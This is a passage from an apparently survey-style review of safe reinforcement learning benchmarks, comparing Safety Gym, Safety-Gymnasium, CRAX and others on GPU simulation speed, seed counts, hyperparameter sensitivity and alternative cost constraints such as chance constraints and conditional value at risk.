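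| Number of copies | Memory ran out beyond 256 | Throughput kept rising into the thousands |

A GPU is fast because it does the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once. When it simulates only one scene, most of it sits idle, and MJX can be ten times slower than ordinary MuJoCo. CRAX's advantage therefore depends on simulating thousands of robots at once. This suits PPO but would not help someone who wants to watch one robot or control a real one.

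CRAX's peak speeds were 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's. The CRAX paper's abstract claims "up to 200x" for training, but this test measured only simulation throughput. Training also includes network updates, which take up a larger share of the time as simulation gets faster. On the task with the 180-fold difference, Safety-Gymnasium ran about 5,600 steps per second, or 179 microseconds per step, while CRAX took 1 microsecond per step. If network updates added 1 microsecond per step in both suites, a training step would take 180 microseconds in Safety-Gymnasium and 2 in CRAX, so CRAX would still train 90 times as fast.

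Running the test on an H100 also favours CRAX, because the GPU is expensive and Safety-Gymnasium's physics cannot use it. Tomilin and colleagues do not compare the suites at equal cost.

### Six days or most of a year

A study's design determines its size. In the table below, 20,000 steps per second is the highest speed that Safety-Gymnasium reached in the test, and 1 million is roughly CRAX's highest. Both columns exclude network updates.

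| Study | Environment steps | At 20,000 per second | At 1 million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, all 18 environments | 10.8 billion | 6 days | 3 hours |
| Safety Gym, the six-environment subset | 2.25 billion | 31 hours | 38 minutes |
| CRAX, main study | 960 billion | 556 days | 11 days |
| CRAX, 20 seeds at level 1 | 640 billion | 370 days | 7 days |
| CRAX, tests of different settings | 217 billion | 126 days | 2.5 days |

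The Safety Gym total covers the five algorithms, three seeds and 18 environments that Ray and colleagues used, with the six Doggo environments needing ten times as many steps per run as the other 12:

$$5\times 3\times(12\times 10^7+6\times 10^8)=1.08\times 10^{10}.$$

Doggo, the legged robot, accounts for 9 billion of these 10.8 billion steps. Leaving it out would have cut the study to about a day at this speed, which may help explain why so many later papers use only Point and Car.

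The CRAX total multiplies the numbers of methods (including PPO), tasks, levels, seeds and steps per run:

$$8\times 8\times 3\times 10\times 5\times 10^8=9.6\times 10^{11}.$$

Tomilin and colleagues write that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one H100 and would take "close to a year" on Safety-Gymnasium. Both estimates seem too short for ten seeds, which amount to 960 billion steps. Finishing in two weeks would require an average of 794,000 steps per second, but PPO ran at 621,000 on Reach, and the humanoid, which appears in two of the eight tasks, peaked at 340,000 even in the throughput test. Safety-Gymnasium would need a year and a half at 20,000 steps per second.

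Both estimates make sense with five seeds. The study would then have 480 billion steps, which would take two weeks at an average of 397,000 steps per second and 278 days at 20,000. Tomilin and colleagues also describe the evaluation as "hundreds of training runs", which fits five seeds (960 runs) but not ten (1,920). They may therefore have written this passage before they doubled the number of seeds, though they also mention "trillions" of steps, which is too many for either version.

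The training runs are independent, so a laboratory with 20 such CPU machines could also finish the five-seed version on Safety-Gymnasium in two weeks. Budget therefore limits a group with one machine much more than a company with a data centre.

### How many seeds are enough

Extra runs show how much chance affects a result. Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the eight level 1 tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. Each interval is a range around the average of the runs, built to contain the true average about 95% of the time. They expressed its half-width, the distance from the average to either end, as a percentage of the average.

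| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | About 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |

With three seeds and an average reward of 50, a typical interval would run from 30 to 70. With five seeds, it would run from 39 to 61, which is still too wide to distinguish a method that earns 50 from one that earns 55.

Some of the early improvement is arithmetic. The usual formula for the half-width with $n$ runs is

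$$h=\frac{t_{n-1}\,s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the spread of the scores and $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that allows for how poorly a few runs reveal that spread. The multiplier $t_{n-1}/\sqrt n$ is 9.0 for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. Two seeds, the number used for GUARD, are therefore a particularly bad choice, and a third seed is worth far more than an eleventh.

A narrow interval can also occur by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs did not. Stopping at three seeds would have hidden this variation. On the hardest tasks, intervals were still about 30% with 20 seeds because in some runs the agent never learned a useful policy.

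These percentages are averages over all eight methods and over both reward and cost, and they become very large when the average score is close to zero. In Lift, where one method earned hardly any reward, the figure reached 382% at two seeds. Three-seed studies can still be useful if they average over many environments. Ray and colleagues averaged their scores over 18, which should have cancelled out much of the chance variation. If the environments had equally large, independent errors of 40%, the error in the overall average would be about $40/\sqrt{18}$, or 9%. Most comparisons in later papers rely on scores for a single environment, which don't benefit from this averaging.

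### One setting reverses a ranking

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the algorithms' settings on Goal, Push and Reach, using three seeds for each combination. The most revealing result concerns PPO's clip setting, $\epsilon$, which restricts how much one update can change the policy. PPO compares the new policy's probability of an action with the old policy's, as a ratio $\rho$, and maximises the average of

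$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than usual. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the algorithm therefore gains nothing by making a good action more than 30% likelier in one update. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it gains nothing beyond 10%.

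These are the results for Push at level 1 after 300 million steps, with reward first and cost second. FOCOPS does not use the clip setting, so it has only one result.

| Method | Clip of 0.3 | Clip of 0.2 | Clip of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 75.3 / 24.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 66.7 / 25.4 | 82.1 / 25.9 |
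| FOCOPS | 50.3 / 24.2 | | |

When the PPO clip is at its default of 0.3, FOCOPS earns the most reward by a wide margin, but when the clip is 0.1, FOCOPS earns the least. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, even with three seeds. PPO-Lagrangian earned 25.3, 32.1 and 26.6 in three separate experiments with a clip of 0.3, so its 81.2 with a clip of 0.1 is far outside the normal variation. FOCOPS doesn't catch up even with better settings of its own. Its best reward within the cost threshold was 71.2, which took 500 million steps.

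The main study used a clip of 0.3 throughout, and three of FOCOPS's six wins there were on Push. Those three wins may be due more to this default hurting the other algorithms' performance than to any strength of FOCOPS, though Tomilin and colleagues tested other clip values only at level 1. The default came from Brax, an earlier GPU simulator, where developers had chosen it for robots that run with no safety requirement.

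The same change raised reward on the other two tasks. On Reach, P3O's reward rose from 28.9 to 116.4, slightly more than the 112.9 that FOCOPS earned with its default settings. On Goal, the gain was only about three points.

Unlike reward, cost mostly stayed close to 25 for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, whatever the settings. The settings that control the safety mechanism, such as the multiplier's step size, affected reward less than ordinary ones like the clip. A new safe algorithm can therefore look much better than an old one simply because its developers tuned the ordinary part of PPO more carefully. Detecting this takes many runs. Testing the settings that Tomilin and colleagues list takes 585 runs, or about four months of simulation at Safety-Gymnasium's best speed.

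### Smaller task sets and recorded data

The simplest way to save time is to run fewer tasks. Safety Gym's six-environment subset needs about a fifth of the steps of the full set, so a group could run the subset with 14 seeds in no more steps than the full set takes with three. The results would be more reliable but cover a narrower range of tasks. Doggo still accounts for two thirds of the subset's steps, but without it no robot in the subset would have to learn to walk.

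Another approach is offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect new ones. DSRL, a collection of such recordings for safe reinforcement learning, covers 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Recording the episodes required simulation, but researchers who reuse them need the simulator only to test the finished policy.

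However, the recordings may not include the behaviour the designer wants. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addresses one version of this problem. Some offline methods train a network to predict the next action from the recent past and two labels, the reward and the cost still to come. To use the trained network, the designer sets the first cost label to the threshold. But if few recorded episodes had a total cost near the threshold, the network has had little training with that label and may choose unsafe actions.

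Their method, B2R, first discards every recorded episode whose total cost $C$ exceeds the threshold $d$. It then shifts the cost labels $\hat C_t$ of the others so that they all start at $d$:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+(d-C).$$

Suppose the threshold is 20 and an episode had a total cost of 5. Its labels originally fell from 5 to 0 and now fall from 20 to 15, while the recorded actions stay the same. The network learns to connect the label it will receive in use with all the safe episodes, including very careful ones. In a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10, an agent that learned only from driving at the limit kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit, while B2R drove smoothly within it.

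B2R met the safety requirement in 35 of the 38 tasks, a much higher share than the safe algorithms achieved in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks. The comparison is unfair because B2R, as an offline method, starts with recordings of safe behaviour, while an ordinary agent has to discover that behaviour for itself.

Recordings also help when people have to judge what is safe, since nobody can label billions of steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses two kinds of judgement about short stretches of recorded behaviour: which of two stretches does the task better, and whether each is safe. Earlier methods learned a reward function and a cost function from such judgements, then trained a policy on both. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in the two functions add up over long episodes, so their method, PRESA, adjusts the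 policy directly from the judgements. In their experiments, which included labels from real people, PRESA did better than offline methods that had the true reward and cost.

However, offline learning leaves out safe exploration, which was Safety Gym's main focus. An agent that learns from recordings does no harm during training because it takes no actions, so its cost rate is uninformative.

### The limits of GPU simulation

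GPU simulation speeds up trial and error but restricts what researchers can simulate. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that MJX lacks some of ordinary MuJoCo's collision types, which limits the scenes that CRAX can offer. In the original version of MJX, which uses the JAX library, cylinders and ellipsoids can collide only with other simple shapes, and soft bodies do not work. Objects with detailed surfaces are possible but slow to simulate. MuJoCo's developers recommend fewer than about 32 vertices per object when two such objects can collide.

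Crowded scenes also slow simulation, especially on a GPU. A CPU can rule out pairs of objects that are far apart and skip the detailed check. A GPU handles this shortcut poorly because it works best when every copy of the scene follows the same instructions. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten objects to 190 for twenty. When MuJoCo's developers increased the number of humanoids in a scene from one to ten, MJX slowed more steeply than ordinary MuJoCo. CRAX's speed with one robot is therefore a poor guide to its speed in a room full of loose objects.

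PPO discards each batch of experience after using it. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC store experience and learn from it repeatedly, as Ray and colleagues suggested, but they benefit less from a GPU simulator. On CRAX's Reach task, a 500-million-step run took 41 minutes with SAC and 13 with PPO, or 4.9 and 1.6 microseconds per step. Since PPO's 1.6 microseconds covered both simulation and learning, at least two thirds of SAC's time must have gone to work other than simulation, such as network updates and fetching stored experience.

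SAC could still be as good a choice as PPO, because it stores experience and so may need fewer steps. If it needed a tenth as many, it would finish well before PPO. Tomilin and colleagues gave both algorithms the same number of steps, so their test doesn't show whether SAC needs fewer. They also stored only the latest million steps, which with 2,048 parallel robots is about 488 steps from each, less than half of a 1,000-step episode. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier met the cost threshold in all four tasks they tried.

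A camera image contains far more data than the usual observation. Stored at one byte per colour, a 64-by-64-pixel image takes up 12,288 bytes, while Point's 62 readings take up 248. At a million steps per second, the computer would have to move 12 gigabytes of images every second if it rendered them on the CPU. Brax had this problem because its physics ran on the GPU but its renderer did not. *PixelBrax* (McInroe and Garcin, 2025) moved the renderer to the GPU as well and reported speeds about a hundred times those of benchmarks that render on the CPU. In its test, the CPU-based tasks slowed down as the number of parallel copies grew.

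CRAX also renders images quickly on the GPU, but on five of its eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from them, not even PPO, which was trained without a safety constraint.

Researchers have used much of the gain in speed to train for more steps. A Point run in Safety Gym took 10 million steps, or a little over eight minutes at 20,000 steps per second. A CRAX run takes 500 million steps, which is the same time at 1 million steps per second. This is a reasonable use of a fast simulator, but groups without a modern GPU cannot easily reproduce the results.

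To track safety over these long runs, Tomilin and colleagues measure cumulative violation, the average amount by which the episodic cost exceeded the threshold during training, as a fraction of the threshold:

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\bigl(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\bigr)\,dt.$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's episodic cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. An agent with a cost of 50 throughout would score 1 at a threshold of 25. Unlike Ray and colleagues' cost rate, this measure excludes cost below the threshold. When the humanoid had to run under a speed limit, P3O scored more than 1, although its final policy was safe, with a cost of 19.3. Of the four safe methods in this comparison, P3O learned fastest on average and had the highest violation in every task except Circle. In every task where PPO-PID or PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the threshold, PPO-PID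 exceeded it by less, as its designers intended.

### Faster engines in late 2026

Some of these limits apply mainly to the original version of MJX. MuJoCo Warp, a newer version developed jointly by Nvidia and Google DeepMind, handles detailed shapes and scenes with many contacts much better. According to its October 2026 documentation, it scales better than MJX on nearly every workload. It runs on Nvidia's GPUs. It still performs poorly on single mechanisms with more than about 60 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), but the robots in CRAX have at most 23.

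Users can select MuJoCo Warp from within MJX by changing one option, so moving a suite like CRAX to it may not require a complete rewrite. But the speed depends on how a JAX program calls MuJoCo Warp. On a humanoid scene, MuJoCo's developers measured 3.35 million steps per second for MuJoCo Warp alone and 2.96 million when a JAX program called it. The speed fell to 800,000 when MuJoCo Warp had to prepare its list of GPU operations again at every step.

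MuJoCo Warp also has some properties that matter for a safety benchmark:

- Users have to set the maximum number of contacts in advance. If a scene exceeds it, the simulation's behaviour is undefined. A separate limit applies to contact sensors, which ignore any contacts beyond it, so a cost function that relies on them could miss a collision.
- On a GPU, the same program can give slightly different results each time. A seed then no longer fixes the whole run, and another group may be unable to reproduce a rare accident exactly.
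- Its renderer uses simple lighting, and the work grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A 256-by-256 image takes 16 times as much work as a 64-by-64 one.

MuJoCo Warp is also part of Newton, an open-source physics engine from Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. The Linux Foundation took on the project in September 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025), and version 1.0 came out in March 2026 (Çelebi, 2026). According to Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, MuJoCo Warp on one of the company's recent GPUs is 252 times as fast as MJX for walking and running tasks and 475 times as fast for handling objects.

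The 252-fold speedup is not a reliable estimate of how much faster CRAX would run. The announcement does not describe the scenes behind these figures, and the published speeds for a single humanoid, 3.35 million for MuJoCo Warp and 950,000 for MJX, differ by a factor of only 3.5 and may have been measured on different hardware. The largest gains probably come from scenes with many contacts, where MJX is slowest. Such gains would still help safe reinforcement learning, because cluttered rooms and robot hands are the hardest things to simulate with the current GPU suites.

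Newton also has its own way of computing collisions between complicated shapes. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* states that without it, MuJoCo fills in any hollows in an object's shape. A mug would become solid, and a robot finger could not fit through its handle.

NVIDIA's training framework, Isaac Lab, is moving in the same direction. Isaac Lab 3.0, whose second beta came out in June 2026, can run a task on either Newton or NVIDIA's older engine, PhysX. However, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 6.0 of Isaac Sim, the simulator that Isaac Lab builds on, list Newton support as experimental, and PhysX is still the default in NVIDIA's *Release notes* from late 2026.

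Being able to switch engines would let researchers train a policy on one and measure its cost on the other. This would reveal policies that are safe only because of a quirk in how one engine simulates contacts. Researchers would have to add the safety part to Isaac Lab themselves, since Tomilin and colleagues' survey of benchmarks lists it as having no focus on safety.

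## What the suites have in common and what none of them tests

The suites use different robots and physics engines, but the dangers they simulate are similar. This table compares the six general-purpose suites and leaves out the smaller ones, those for multiple agents and those for damaged robots.

| Suite | Engine | Robots | Kinds of cost | What makes a task harder | Observations | Runs on a GPU |
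|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | MuJoCo | Point, Car, Doggo | Area, contact | More obstacles (levels 0–2) | Sensor readings, camera | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium | MuJoCo; Isaac Gym for hands | Wheeled and legged robots, hands | Area, contact, speed, joint range | More obstacles or walls (levels 0–2) | Sensor readings, camera | Hands only |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | PyBullet | Ball, Car, Drone, Ant | Area, contact, speed | A harder body (no levels) | Sensor readings | No |
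| safe-control-gym | PyBullet | Cart-pole, simple quadrotors | Any limit on state or input | Stronger disturbances (no levels) | Measured state, with optional noise | No |
| GUARD | MuJoCo | Eleven, including arms and a drone | Area, contact | A harder body, more hazards (no levels) | Sensor readings | No |
| CRAX | MJX | Eight, from Point to Humanoid | Area, contact, speed, height | More hazards or a tighter limit (levels 1–3) | Sensor readings, camera | Yes |

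### Four triggers

Almost every cost in these suites applies when the robot enters a forbidden area, touches an object, exceeds a speed or moves a joint out of its range. CRAX's low ceiling is a forbidden area above the robot, and its Lift task treats the floor as an object that some feet must not touch. The smaller suites have a few exceptions, such as Safety-MuJoCo's cost for large motor commands and a cost for tilting a coffee mug.

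These triggers are popular partly because they are easy to program. A physics engine already computes every position, velocity and contact, so a cost function needs only a line or two of code. But such a cost describes a single instant and usually ignores how much damage the robot does. A robot that leans gently on a Safety Gym pillar for 50 steps gets a total cost of 50, while one that hits the pillar at full speed and bounces off gets a cost of 1.

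### What an average of 25 permits

Suppose a robot has a cost of 0 in nine test episodes and 250 in the tenth. Its average cost is 25, so it passes at the usual threshold. A second robot has a cost of 25 in all ten episodes and gets the same score.

Which robot is worse depends on what the cost stands for. If it stands for time in a hot room, 25 steps may be harmless and 250 may destroy the motors, so the first robot is worse. If it stands for contact with a person, the second robot may well be worse, because it touches someone in every episode. The average cost does not distinguish between these cases.

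The threshold does limit how often very bad episodes can occur. Costs are never negative, so if the average is 25, at most 10% of episodes can reach a cost of 250 and at most 2.5% can reach 1,000. The first robot reaches the 10% maximum for episodes with a cost of 250.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which the best policy under a limit $c$ on average damage makes a damaging move with probability $c/(1+c)$. This probability fits a game in which each damaging move adds 1 unit of damage and the other move ends the episode. In such a game with $c=5$, about one episode in six would have no damage and about one in seven would have more than 10 units. If the limit of 5 applies to every episode instead, the best policy always causes exactly 5 units of damage.

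The formal definition in the CRAX paper is stricter than the test. Tomilin and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within the threshold from every starting state, but they report costs averaged over random layouts. A robot that exceeds the threshold every time it starts in one particular layout would violate the definition, but it could still pass if its average cost over all layouts stayed within the threshold.

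### Other constraints, applied to the same episodes

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$ and $C$ the total cost of an episode. The table applies several constraints to the two robots, treating the frequencies in their ten episodes as the true probabilities. The tolerated probability for the chance constraints is 0.05.

| Constraint | Formula | Nine episodes at 0, one at 250 | Ten episodes at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
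| Average | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 25$ | Passes (25) | Passes (25) |
| Chance, total cost | $P(C>25)\le 0.05$ | Fails (0.1) | Passes (0) |
| Chance, any unsafe step | $P(c_t>0\text{ for some }t)\le 0.05$ | Fails (0.1) | Fails (1) |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}(C)\le 25$ | Fails (250) | Passes (25) |
| Almost-sure, total cost | $P(C\le 25)=1$ | Fails | Passes |
| Per-step, average | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le\xi$ for every $t$ | Passes if $\xi$ is at least 0.1 | Depends on timing |
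| Per-step, almost-sure | $P(c_t=0)=1$ for every $t$ | Fails | Fails |

Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst fraction $1-\alpha$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C-z,\,0)\bigr]\right\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, conditional value at risk averages the worst tenth of episodes, which for the first robot is the single episode at 250. With $\alpha=0.8$, it averages the worst two episodes and equals 125. With $\alpha=0$, it equals the ordinary average over all episodes.

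The average cost at each step, taken across episodes, depends on when the unsafe steps happen. For the first robot, it never exceeds 0.1, because at most one of the ten episodes is unsafe at any step. For the second robot, it is about 0.025 at each step if the unsafe steps fall at random times. But if the second robot clips a hazard from step 100 to step 124 in every episode, the average at those steps is 1.

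An average constraint can replace a chance constraint only if its threshold is very low. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of any unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$P(\text{any unsafe step})\le\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A threshold of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. A threshold of 25 doesn't limit that share at all, because the corresponding upper bound is 2,500%. The agent in Wizwand's results could therefore meet the threshold and still collide in half of its episodes.

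Chance constraints also have a weakness, because they give the robot no reason to limit the damage once an episode counts as unsafe. A robot that is perfectly safe in 96% of episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the others in a hazard meets a 5% chance constraint, although its average cost is 40.

### Which constraints the suites use

Most of the suites judge safety by average cost. safe-control-gym instead sets constraints on each step, and GUARD's threshold of zero has almost the same effect. None of the six uses a chance constraint or conditional value at risk to rank algorithms in its main results. Tomilin and colleagues write that users can easily extend CRAX to support other constraints, but their experiments use only average cost.

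Algorithms for the other constraints exist. PPO-Sauté, one of the methods in the CRAX study, is designed to keep the cost of every episode within the threshold. Wachi and colleagues therefore list it under almost-sure constraints, while CRAX scores it on average cost. That scoring could be unfair, because protecting every episode may mean giving up reward that an average constraint would let the agent earn. But in most of the CRAX tasks PPO-Sauté's average cost exceeded the threshold, so at least some of its episodes must have exceeded it too.

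Wachi and colleagues also found that the main software libraries, including SafePO and OmniSafe, mostly implement algorithms that limit total cost, either on average or almost surely. These algorithms are usually designed for safety after training. Methods for almost-sure per-step constraints are more often designed for safety during training as well, which was the original focus of Safety Gym.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots with chance constraints, which they consider a natural way to express requirements such as avoiding collisions. Their method limits the expected value of a number that depends on the whole episode. For example, if the number is 1 when the robot ever leaves the safe region and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability that the robot leaves. A researcher could score any of the suites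 this way without changing the robots or tasks.

Formal guarantees for such constraints need a lot of data. One condition in the safety proof of Mestres and colleagues requires at least

$$N\ge\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes per update, where $B$ bounds the safety measurement, $\epsilon$ is the error allowed in its estimate and $\bar\delta$ is the chance of failure per update. For a chance constraint with $B=1$, an error of 0.01 and $\bar\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 88,000 episodes, compared with the 30 per update that Ray and colleagues used for Point. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

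### Safety rules that depend on order

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "do not enter the room until the machine is off". Entering the room is safe at one time and unsafe at another, so the robot's position alone does not determine the cost. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, can express such rules with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". This rule would be

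$$\neg\,\text{in room}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;\text{machine off},$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until".

*JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, in which a single policy must carry out many different instructions. Its four environments are a grid of letters, a flat area with coloured zones, a warehouse and a Franka robot arm. The arm runs on MJX, while the other three run directly in JAX. In the zone environment, the policy receives 69 numbers, including lidar readings, and outputs two, so the agent resembles Safety Gym's Point. The whole training loop runs on the GPU, which cut the time for ten seeds of one algorithm from 13.4 hours to 3.7 minutes.

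The score is the share of instructions that the agent satisfies. An instruction can include a safety rule, such as avoiding obstacles on the way to a goal, and a single unsafe step then fails the whole instruction. If the instruction were to avoid hazards throughout, the first of the two robots above would score 90% and the second 0%. The benchmark has no separate cost or cost threshold. An agent that never reaches the goal fails the same instruction as one that drives through a hazard on the way, so the score alone does not show how safe the agent is.

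Jackermeier and colleagues found that algorithms able to plan for the whole instruction did poorly when the environment had many distinct conditions to track. Other algorithms did better with many conditions but handled one subgoal at a time. This could be unsafe if completing the first subgoal leaves the robot somewhere with no safe route to the next.

### Three ways to make a task harder

Safe algorithms usually earn less reward at higher difficulty levels, but sometimes this is because the task itself is harder, even without safety constraints. Comparing them with PPO, which ignores those constraints, can help identify the cause. If PPO earns the same reward at two levels and a safe algorithm earns less at the higher one, the higher level has made the task harder to do safely but no harder when safety is ignored.

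Adding obstacles passes this check when the robot can move through them. In CRAX's Reach task, the number of hazards rises from seven at level 2 to ten at level 3. PPO's reward hardly changes (204 and 206), while PPO-Lagrangian's falls from 67 to 19, with costs just under the threshold at both levels. In Goal, however, PPO's reward falls from 30.0 to 25.7 between the same levels. The number of solid hazards stays at eight, so they don't explain the drop. But the goals shrink, and a smaller goal requires more precise driving even with nothing to avoid.

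Tightening a safety limit reduces the reward that even a perfect safe agent could earn. In CRAX's Circle task, the boundaries at level 2 leave room for a circle with a radius of 1.05, while the most rewarding radius is 1.5. The reward formula gives a robot moving at the same speed on the smaller circle $1/(1+0.45)$, or 69%, of the full reward. PPO earned 127, so a robot that stayed on the smaller circle would earn about 88. CRPO earned 88.4 at a cost of 24.4. Its 30% lower reward than PPO's is roughly the reduction expected from obeying the boundaries, rather than a weakness of the algorithm.

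At level 3, the same calculation gives 84, but the best result under the threshold was 57.7. The calculation ignores the second hazard, which may explain part of this gap. The algorithms' weaknesses may explain the rest.

The effect of a harder body is clearest in Safety-Gymnasium, which uses the same Goal task with five robots. The table averages the results of the study's eight safe algorithms at level 1:

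| Robot | Average share of PPO's reward | Algorithms that met the cost threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 57% | 4 of 8 |
| Car | 49% | 4 of 8 |
| Racecar | 53% | 5 of 8 |
| Ant | 25% | 6 of 8 |
| Doggo | 9% | 6 of 8 |

The algorithms met the threshold more often with the legged robots than with the wheeled ones, although legged robots are harder to control. They also earned far less reward with the legged robots, so much of this apparent safety comes from robots that hardly move. As with Doggo in Safety Gym, the main difficulty seems to be learning to walk while a penalty discourages movement, so results with robots that are harder to control reflect both safety and control. Training the robot to walk before adding the constraint, as Tomilin and colleagues did in some experiments, helps to separate the two.

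Levels with the same number are not generally comparable across suites. Level 0 of Safety Gym's Goal task has nothing to avoid, and CRAX has no such level. Level 1 of Goal has eight hazards in Safety-Gymnasium and twelve in CRAX. PPO with the Point robot has an average cost of about 48 on this level in Safety-Gymnasium and 100 in CRAX, but these costs are not comparable because the two suites calculate them differently. CRAX's level 1 speed limits, however, do match Safety-Gymnasium's.

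### People, and accidents that almost never happen

Ray and colleagues motivated Safety Gym with the example of robots that must never injure people while exploring, but none of the six suites includes a person in the scene. The closest thing is Safety Gym's gremlin, a moving obstacle. The Safety-Gymnasium paper lists human-centred constraints among the topics it does not fully cover.

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a benchmark for robots that work with people, is an exception outside these suites. It includes a safety shield, a separate mechanism that provably keeps the person safe whatever the policy does. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it means the benchmark measures how well the agent works while the shield protects people, rather than whether it has learned to be careful around them.

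The suites also do not test rare, severe accidents. If one episode in 1,000 ends in a disaster with a cost of 1, disasters add only 0.001 to the average cost per episode, which is negligible against the usual threshold of 25. For that threshold to rule out disasters more frequent than one in 1,000 episodes, each disaster would need a cost of 25,000.

A Lagrangian method would handle such a cost badly. With 30 episodes per batch, the measured cost would be 0 in the 97% of batches without a disaster and would average 833 per episode in a batch with one. With SafePO's step size of 0.035 and the plain update rule, the multiplier would jump by about 28 after a disaster, then fall by 0.875 after each batch without one. It would return to zero after about 32 batches, which is roughly the average gap between disasters.

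Testing for rare accidents is easier than training against them. CRAX's main results average over 128 test episodes. Even if none contained an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free episodes. At 1,000 steps each, those episodes would run in 30 seconds at CRAX's highest throughput, or 25 minutes at Safety-Gymnasium's. The simulators are fast enough for such tests, but their tasks contain no rare, severe accidents.

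### Separate thresholds, new dangers and unknown costs

If each kind of cost has its own threshold, as the CMDP allows, a Lagrangian method needs one multiplier for each:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\bigl(J_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr).$$

The main comparisons in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX use a single limit on total cost, so an agent can make up for more collisions by spending less time in hazards. Some of the code needed to test separate limits already exists. Safety Gym reports each kind of cost separately, and safe-control-gym lets researchers set several limits at once.

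The suites also rarely test agents on a kind of danger that was absent from training. Such a test is hard to add to Safety Gym because its lidar would need separate readings for a new type of object, and the trained network has no inputs for them. A camera, or one set of readings for all obstacles, would avoid this problem. safe-control-gym is a partial exception because researchers can train a controller with one disturbance and test it with another, but a heavier pole differs much less from the training conditions than an unfamiliar hazard would.

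In all six suites, the designer also writes the cost function in advance. Real users may recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. The suites can at least support experiments with learned costs, such as those Chirra and colleagues ran on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In their method, an evaluator marks a whole stretch of behaviour unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. The method then treats a situation as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

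This can make the agent too cautious. If the robot always crosses the same harmless patch of floor on its way to a hazard, the patch will appear mostly in unsafe stretches, and the agent will learn to avoid it. Shorter stretches reduce the error but require more feedback. Chirra and colleagues used single-step stretches in the Goal task because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly. The agents earned an average reward of 24.65 at a cost of 35, almost as good as the best run with the true cost. But the feedback came from a script, whereas people would make mistakes and soon tire of judging single steps.

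### Is simplicity worth it?

A good argument for simple tests is that they make algorithms easier to compare. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as a standard formalism for safe exploration, and OpenAI presented Safety Gym as a standardised way to compare algorithms. Zhao and colleagues make a similar case for evaluating algorithms on one unified platform. If every group built its own realistic kitchen or factory, it would be hard to tell whether a better score came from the algorithm or the environment. Simple costs also make failures easier to diagnose. There is also little reason to trust an algorithm near people if it cannot keep a two-motor robot out of painted circles.

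This is a strong case for keeping the simple tasks, but a weaker one for scoring them only by average cost. Simple costs have also not made the algorithms as comparable as one would hope. Scores still depend heavily on how researchers code and tune an algorithm, as the three versions of CPO and the clip setting in CRAX showed.

Several of the missing measurements could be made with existing tasks. Researchers could publish the cost of every test episode instead of only the average. For a CRAX policy, that would be 128 numbers, enough to compute the average of the worst tenth and the share of episodes over any threshold. Publishing the number of unsafe steps in each episode would also show how many episodes were completely safe. The simulator already computes all of this during the test. Tests with people in the scene, unfamiliar hazards or disasters would require new environments, which would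 be harder to standardise.

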